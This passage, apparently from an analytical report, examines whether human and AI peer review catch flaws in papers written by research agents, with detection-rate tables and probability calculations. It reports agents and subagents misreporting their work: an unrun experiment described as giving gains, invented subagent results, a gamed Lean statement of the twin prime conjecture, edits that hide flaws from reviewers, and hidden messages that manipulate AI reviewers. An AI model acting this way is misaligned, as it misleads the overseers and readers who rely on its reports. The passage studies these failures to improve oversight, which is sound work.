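The team published two of the three reviews and a summary of all three. None of these mentions the overlap or an error visible in the paper. According to the text, adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference to accuracy, but a figure in the paper shows the version with attention reaching 100%, far above the basic network.

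The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 wrote that the penalty acts on the network's hidden state, its running summary of the sequence. The paper's wording suggests this, but in the code the penalty acts only on the representations of individual symbols, before the network processes the sequence. Another reviewer recommended acceptance but admitted they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

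The paper on wrong labels reported a small improvement from temperature scaling, a way to adjust a model's stated confidence. The agent had written code for temperature scaling but never used it, so the reported improvement is a fabrication, though not necessarily a deliberate one. The team thinks the agent drew on its plans and unused code when it wrote the paper and failed to notice that the experiment had never been run. One reviewer complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, but could not have known from the paper that the experiment was missing.

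Something similar happened in the pest paper, which described "multi-dataset training". The agent had tried to train one model on three datasets, but the code failed, so it trained a separate model on each. One reviewer found the description unclear and gave the paper a 3, while another praised its analysis of multi-dataset training and gave it a 7. The paper also stated that its main dataset had 25,126 images, but the experiments used only about 2,500 because the developers themselves had cut the dataset to a tenth to save time. None of the three reviewers questioned the number.

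These false statements remained in the papers even though people had screened them. Lu and colleagues' criteria for choosing which papers to submit included whether the code correctly implemented the idea.

### Two papers judged by people who had studied the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission.

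One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike the data it was built for. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

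These judges had spent months on the same question, so they knew which approaches were promising and what earlier work had achieved. Conferences often cannot find such reviewers because they match papers to people automatically. One judge, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, recognised that part of the agent's contribution was exactly what an earlier group had done. Ordinary reviewers see only the hypothesis left at the end, but another judge, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, could also comment on how the work had developed. He observed in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

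They objected mainly to the agents' reasoning and choice of data. Africa wrote that the five personality traits in the first paper appeared hand-picked, that the small training set had little justification, and that one of the measures might be circular. Nguyen objected that the second agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. Both found the writing very hard to follow, even after the team had asked the agents for a more readable version.

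A reviewer without inside knowledge could have made many of these objections. An AI reviewer that the agents could use saw only the finished paper and raised several of them, including the one about the hand-picked traits. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of their AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The experts differed from the AI reviewers mainly in treating a few of the flaws as fatal.

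The judges may have been too harsh. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have preferred their own approach. They did not review human papers under the same conditions, which would have shown how much this affected their judgments. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second attempt at the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had most of the same problems, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain them.

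### No gaming found in the logs

The judges graded the finished papers. The team separately read all the agents' saved code and the record of their model calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents had started with more ambitious claims and dropped them when the results were poor.

The record did contain five cases of subagents, the helpers an agent delegates work to, inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent, which the team had told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the final paper.

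Africa, by contrast, wrote that the results in the paper he reviewed seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both findings can be right, because an agent can make choices after seeing some results and still report those choices openly. Kirgis and colleagues counted only deception in favour of an attractive but unsupported result as gaming, though some of their collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was close to gaming. The team may also have missed some gaming, since it gives no detection rate for its reading of the logs. Outsiders can check only one of the two runs in detail, because the team withheld the other run's logs while the original paper was unpublished.

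### Five papers and their verdicts

The two tests cover only five papers, all about machine learning, and people selected three of them from a larger pool. Other agent-written papers have passed review, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. They add that review decisions depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

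The five verdicts don't match what people found in the records. The accepted paper had serious data leakage, whereas the two papers that the best-informed judges rejected showed no sign of gaming. Passing review therefore shows neither that an agent's study is sound nor that the agent gamed it. The leak in the accepted paper looks like an honest error, since leakage normally inflates scores and the paper reported a failure.

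### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, readers can sometimes get a guarantee that no review of an experiment provides, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

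To use Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and results it has already checked. An author can mark an unproved step with "sorry", so a reader has to check that no "sorry" remains and that nobody has added the missing claim as an axiom. Quartz (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI release, of ten results in August, contained no such gaps.

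If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in Lean itself. The proof contains all the evidence, so readers don't need the run record to judge whether it is correct. Nineteen failed attempts don't make a valid proof any weaker, whereas an agent that reports the best of twenty test scores misleads its readers.

The check can't establish that the formal statement is the one people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Suppose a model formalizes it in Lean by stating that for every whole number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with (q − p)² ≤ 4. In ordinary arithmetic, this is equivalent to the conjecture. But if p and q are natural numbers in Lean, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If q is the smaller prime, the pair therefore satisfies the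 condition, and the statement follows easily from the existence of infinitely many primes.

Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the famous problem would still be open. This would count as gaming. A mathematician who knows how Lean subtracts can catch the mistake by reading one line, which is far less work than checking a long proof.

Checking the formal statement of a problem is harder when the problem is obscure. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. If so, there may be no earlier statements to compare with the formal ones, and someone still has to decide whether the questions were worth asking.

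### Errors found since the release

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others to address problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Checking a proof in Lean catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss.

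Accounts differ on who found it. OpenAI says that it discovered the problem in an internal audit, Fakti.bg reports, while Infobae credits outside experts.

These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because it counts only known problems and many of the proofs have not been independently checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a formal proof may have faults. It had been more confident about the ten results from August, all of which had Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

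Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Readers need to know about those failures to judge how often the model succeeds, just as they would need to know how many manuscripts Yamada and colleagues discarded. The failures don't affect any proof that Lean has checked.

Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague would have rejected it immediately as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and its response called the result a serious hallucination. None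 of these reactions shows that a proof is wrong, since a correct proof can be unreadable and an AI reviewer can reject a claim because it sounds implausible.

A journal can ask for both a readable proof and a formal one. The startup Axiom pairs each proof written for people with a Lean version, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of its results, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Referees of such a paper can focus on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the text and whether the result is interesting.

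## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares how much reviewers caught in the main studies. The figure for the trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) covers the first test paper, which everyone reviewed before any training.

| Study | Reviewer | Material the reviewer had | Flaws to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
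| Godlee and colleagues | *BMJ* reviewers | Manuscript | Eight planted weaknesses | About 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* reviewers | Manuscript | Nine planted major errors | 29% |
| Emerson and colleagues | Reviewers at two orthopaedic journals | Manuscript | Five subtle planted errors | 8% (positive result), 17% (null result) |
| Chauvin and colleagues | The journals' usual reviewers | Manuscript | Switched outcomes | 11% |
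| Chauvin and colleagues | Novices with a checking tool | Manuscript and trial registration | Switched outcomes | 61% |
| Carlisle | One editor | Manuscript | False data | 2% of trials judged false |
| Carlisle | The same editor | Manuscript and patient data | False data | 44% of trials judged false |
| Yamada and colleagues | Workshop reviewers | Paper | Overlapping training and test data | No mention in the published reviews |
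| Litvak | Eleven AI configurations | Paper | 100 planted errors | 30% to 71% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Six models in OpenAIReview | Paper | Planted errors | 33.0% to 71.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Paper | Four flaws in agent-run studies | 47.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Paper, logs and code | The same four flaws | 78.3% |
| Siow and colleagues | Two-model auditor | Full run record | Violations that experts had marked | 83.3% |

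Carlisle's two figures are shares of all the trials in each group, not detection rates.

### Access and skill

Comparisons between studies prove little, because the flaws, the fields and the ways of counting differ. Better evidence comes from Carlisle and from Luo and colleagues, who kept the reviewer the same and changed what the reviewer could see.

Carlisle was presumably just as skilled and suspicious whether or not he had a trial's patient data. He also fitted a statistical model with three factors: whether he had the patient data, whether the trial arrived after the journal changed its policy in March 2019, and the result of his check on the balance between patient groups. Having the data multiplied the odds that he would find false data by 47 (95% credible interval 17 to 144). The date of submission made no clear difference once the model accounted for whether he had the data (odds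 ratio 1.1, 0.4 to 2.8). The effect of having the data is very large, although the model did not adjust for country and every verdict was his own.

In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the same language model caught 31 percentage points more of the flaws with the logs and code than without them, and it raised fewer false alarms.

The reviewer's skill also matters a great deal. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the planted errors, while the much cheaper Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite caught 33.0% using the same reviewing software on the same papers. This 39-point gap is larger than the gain from logs and code in the audit. When the models had only a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about four times as many errors as Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (59.8% against 14.7%).

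A second record also helps little if the reviewer doesn't study it. Jones, Adams and colleagues gave reviewers each trial's registered outcome, but this hardly improved how well the published outcomes matched the registrations. In the small experiment by Queen and colleagues, four people with an hour and the full code found one inserted error between them.

These findings are compatible if access limits which flaws a reviewer can find and skill determines how many of those the reviewer finds. If a share v of all flaws leaves some trace in the reviewer's material, and the reviewer notices a share s of those flaws, the detection rate is v × s, ignoring lucky guesses.

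If half of all flaws leave a trace in the paper, a reviewer who notices 70% of those traces catches 35% of all flaws, and a perfect reader catches only 50%. If the run record has traces of 90% of the flaws, the first reviewer would catch 63% by reading it. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer reads hundreds of log entries as attentively as a paper.

Most of the planted-error benchmarks measure s. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* kept only errors that a reader could in principle find in the paper, so v was close to 100% by design. Better models will raise s but can't raise v.

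### What more reviewers add

Editors rarely rely on one reviewer. If each of three reviewers has a 29% chance of catching an error, and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.71³) that at least one of them catches it. Ten such reviewers would catch 97% of errors.

Reviewers' chances of catching an error aren't independent. Some errors are harder than others for everybody, so one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely. For example, over 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who recommended rejection noticed the biased randomisation, while most reviewers missed the average error.

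Suppose each reviewer has a 69% chance of catching each of three easy errors and a 9% chance of catching each of six hard ones. The average is still 29%, but three reviewers now catch 97% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. Overall they catch 49%, compared with 64% if every error had a 29% chance of being caught. Ten reviewers catch 74% instead of 97%. These numbers are invented, but medical reviewers do seem to miss the same kinds of errors. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, hundreds of studies of published articles have shown that peer reviewers fail to detect widespread methodological errors and gaps in reporting.

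The benchmark of AI systems makes it possible to measure the overlap. These are the six models' detection rates when run in OpenAIReview.

| Model | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 67.0% |

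If the six models' misses were independent, together they would catch 99.3% of the errors (one minus the product of the last column). They caught 83.3% (95% confidence interval 79.7% to 86.9%). The other five models caught 41% of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed, while independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have caught 98%. Adding just one reviewer as good as GPT-5.5, with independent misses, would have raised GPT-5.5's total to 92%, more than adding the other five models did.

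Litvak's results show the same pattern. If his eleven configurations had missed errors independently, we would expect all eleven to miss about 0.02 errors out of 100, but they all missed the same seven. Repeated runs of one model overlap even more in what they miss. Three independent reviewers who each caught 71% of errors would together catch 98%, but running the same model three times found no additional errors.

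A human and an AI system may complement each other better than two AI systems do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found a 23% overlap between the paragraphs that human reviewers and AI systems commented on. In a separate comparison on other papers, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the four cheaper models as a group all agreed on 32%. Claude commented on less than one paragraph per paper that no other model flagged. These comparisons don't show whether reviewers who commented on different paragraphs also caught different errors.

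### What a flag or a clean verdict is worth

Suppose 10% of write-ups are gamed and an auditor has the overall detection and false-positive rates that Luo and colleagues measured. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 write-ups.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed write-ups flagged, of 100 | 47 | 78 |
| Sound write-ups flagged, of 900 | 399 | 270 |
| Chance that a flagged write-up is gamed | 10.5% | 22% |
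| Gamed write-ups cleared, of 100 | 53 | 22 |
| Sound write-ups cleared, of 900 | 501 | 630 |
| Chance that a cleared write-up is gamed | 9.6% | 3.3% |

With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the chance that a cleared write-up is gamed is

b × (1 − d) / (b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × (1 − f)).

An audit of the paper alone hardly changes the probability that a write-up is gamed, whether or not it raises a flag, because it flags gamed write-ups only 1.06 times as often as sound ones. When the audit includes the logs and code, the ratio is 2.6. A clean verdict from that audit cuts the probability of gaming by two thirds, but nearly four in five flagged write-ups are sound. For half the flags to be correct at this base rate and detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 30% to below 9%.

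This calculation counts all four flaws in the audit as gaming. For post-hoc selection alone, a flag from the full-record audit also raises the probability to about 22%, but a clean verdict lowers it only to 4.8%. The calculation also assumes the auditor would do as well on ordinary submissions as on the test projects, where it knew which flaw to look for.

The 10% is an assumption too, and the result depends heavily on it.

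| Share of write-ups gamed | After a flag, paper only | After a flag, full record | After a clean verdict, paper only | After a clean verdict, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 22% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 51% | 72% | 49% | 24% |

The last row is plausible for some agents. Siow and colleagues' auditor flagged 88% of the runs in which agents could access the test files, though nobody confirmed those findings by hand. At a base rate of 50%, even a write-up that passes the full-record audit has about a one in four chance of being gamed.

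Knowing which agent wrote a paper, and how that agent chooses the results it reports, may therefore be more informative than auditing the paper. Medical reviewers say they already take an author's circumstances into account. In the survey reported in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, most respondents said they read an article more carefully when its author disclosed a financial relationship with the drug's maker.

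Adding auditors doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose three auditors with the full record work independently, and a write-up is flagged if any of them objects. They would catch 99% of gamed write-ups but also flag 66% of sound ones. If 10% of all write-ups were gamed, only 14% of the flagged ones would be gamed, down from 22% with one auditor. If all three auditors passed a write-up, the chance that it was gamed would fall to about 0.3%, but that chance would be much higher if their misses overlapped as those of the six models did.

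### Repeated attempts

If a reviewer catches a flaw 71.6% of the time, someone who makes five independent attempts to get it through has an 81% chance (1 − 0.716⁵) of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts | Reviewer catches 71.6% | Reviewer catches 95% | Reviewer catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 49% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 81% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 40% | 10% |

An "attempt" could be a new paper with a flaw of the same kind, or the same paper at another journal. The calculation assumes that a reviewer who catches the flaw always stops the paper, and that the author never fixes it. Like the pooling calculation, it also assumes independence. An author who submits an unchanged paper to the same AI reviewer five times may gain very little, since Litvak's repeated runs found the same errors.

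Trying different reviewers works much better for the author. Of the errors planted in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 16.7% were missed by all six models, and at least 67% were missed by at least one, because the weakest model alone missed that many. An editor who acts on any model's objection would therefore let through a sixth of the errors, while an author who needs approval from only one model, and can choose which, would get at least two thirds through.

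The trials that *Anaesthesia* rejected show that this happens with human authors. By the time Carlisle wrote his paper, 24 of the trials in which he had found false data had been published after another round of editing or review, only three of them in *Anaesthesia*. He had classed 15 of the 24 as zombies. Medical Brief reports that, almost three years later, other journals had published most of the zombie trials he had rejected, sometimes with different data.

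Picking the one write-up that passed review from many is again post-hoc selection, this time of papers rather than models. Yamada and colleagues disclosed how much selection preceded their accepted workshop paper. Without such a count, readers would not know how many tries it took to get a paper accepted.

Comparing a submission with earlier ones can also reveal a problem that no single paper shows. Carlisle received three trials from the same authors that had some patients in common, but with details such as age, height or weight changed. He noticed this only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

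### Where agents' work is easier to check

Human authors have to cooperate before anyone can see their records. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that some authors never sent *Anaesthesia* the patient data it asked for. Carlisle describes how the journal also found it very hard to get universities and other employers to investigate suspicious trials. The operator of a research agent, by contrast, can have software save every command, program and score while the agent works, so the record exists before anyone has a reason to ask for it.

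Such a record is most trustworthy if the software around the agent writes it and the agent can't edit it. Even a protected record may have gaps, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not catch misuse that never appears in the logs.

Reviewers can also rerun an agent's experiments, usually for much less than the cost of repeating a clinical trial. How much they learn depends on what they change in the rerun. In the invented example of the agent that reported the best of twenty models, running the winning program on the same 1,000 test items would give 73% again. That would confirm the score but would not show how the agent had selected the model.

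Testing the program on new items would reveal far more. Its true accuracy is 70%, so it has only about a 2% chance of scoring 73% or more on another 1,000 items. On 10,000 new items, it would almost certainly score between 69% and 71%, and so probably below the best published method. A reviewer could discover that the improvement was not real without learning about the other nineteen models.

A failed rerun is also easier to interpret than most failed replications of human experiments, because the program is identical and only the data are new. In a human experiment, a small difference in procedure may explain the result. But many fields have no supply of new test items, and a lower score doesn't show whether the original score came from gaming, an honest mistake or luck.

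AI review is also cheap. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports a cost of about $204 for 296 reviews by its two strongest models, or roughly 70 cents each, though the reviews covered only the first ten pages of each paper. At that price, a journal that could never pay a second statistician to check every paper may be able to afford several AI reviewers. Journals are starting to buy such services. According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with Refine.ink to include its assessments in their submission process.

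### Where agents' work is harder to check

Writing papers has also become easier. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* describes an argument by Haokun Liu and Chenhao Tan that growing submissions can set off a "review death spiral". Overloaded reviewers become less accurate and acceptance becomes more random, so more people take a chance on submitting weak papers, which adds to the load. Liu and Tan conclude that reviewers must get better at telling good papers from bad ones and that they need AI assistance to do so. Tan also co-wrote the benchmark, and OpenAIReview comes from his university, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

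Even when AI review is cheap, people still have to spend time checking what it flags. If a venue received 10,000 agent write-ups and 10% were gamed, the full-record audit would flag about 3,480, including 2,700 sound ones. Checking them all would take about 1,740 hours at half an hour each. The audit would still miss 217 of the 1,000 gamed write-ups.

The writer and the reviewer may also have the same blind spots. Human researchers in the same field can share bad habits, but they don't normally review their own papers, whereas the same language model can write a study and then review it. A model that doesn't recognise data leakage when it designs an experiment may also miss it in the finished paper. Using a reviewer model from another company should help, but only up to a point, since the six models with overlapping misses came from six different developers.

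None of the benchmarks measures this risk directly, and their results may hide it, because language models planted most of the errors. A model's accidental errors would probably stand out less than the ones it plants. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the model that invented the errors also judged whether reviewers had caught them.

The third difficulty arises when an agent can see a reviewer's score and revise its paper to raise that score. Suppose a draft states that it reports the best of several runs of an experiment, and an AI reviewer objects. The agent can fix the study by choosing the run on validation data and testing it once, or it can delete the sentence. Either change removes the objection, so a reviewer who sees only the new draft may reward both equally. Deleting the sentence turns a visible flaw into an omission, and the only errors that every system in Litvak's test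 missed were seven omissions.

Luo and colleagues cite a report that human researchers had already hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviews, and an experiment in which this method worked quite well. In other studies they cite, researchers manipulated AI reviewers, or the software that assigns reviewers, by changing a paper's abstract or text. Luo and colleagues did not test whether research agents do such things, but they consider it a risk, especially if the agent knows that a language model will review its work.

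The measured detection rates mostly come from papers that nobody had revised to get past the reviewer being tested. Xi and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of such revision when they discarded the errors a model had already found. But they did not report how the same models would have scored on the full set, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly responded to a reviewer's objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than hiding the problem. But an agent trained to get high review scores would have a stronger incentive to find whatever wording the reviewer accepts.
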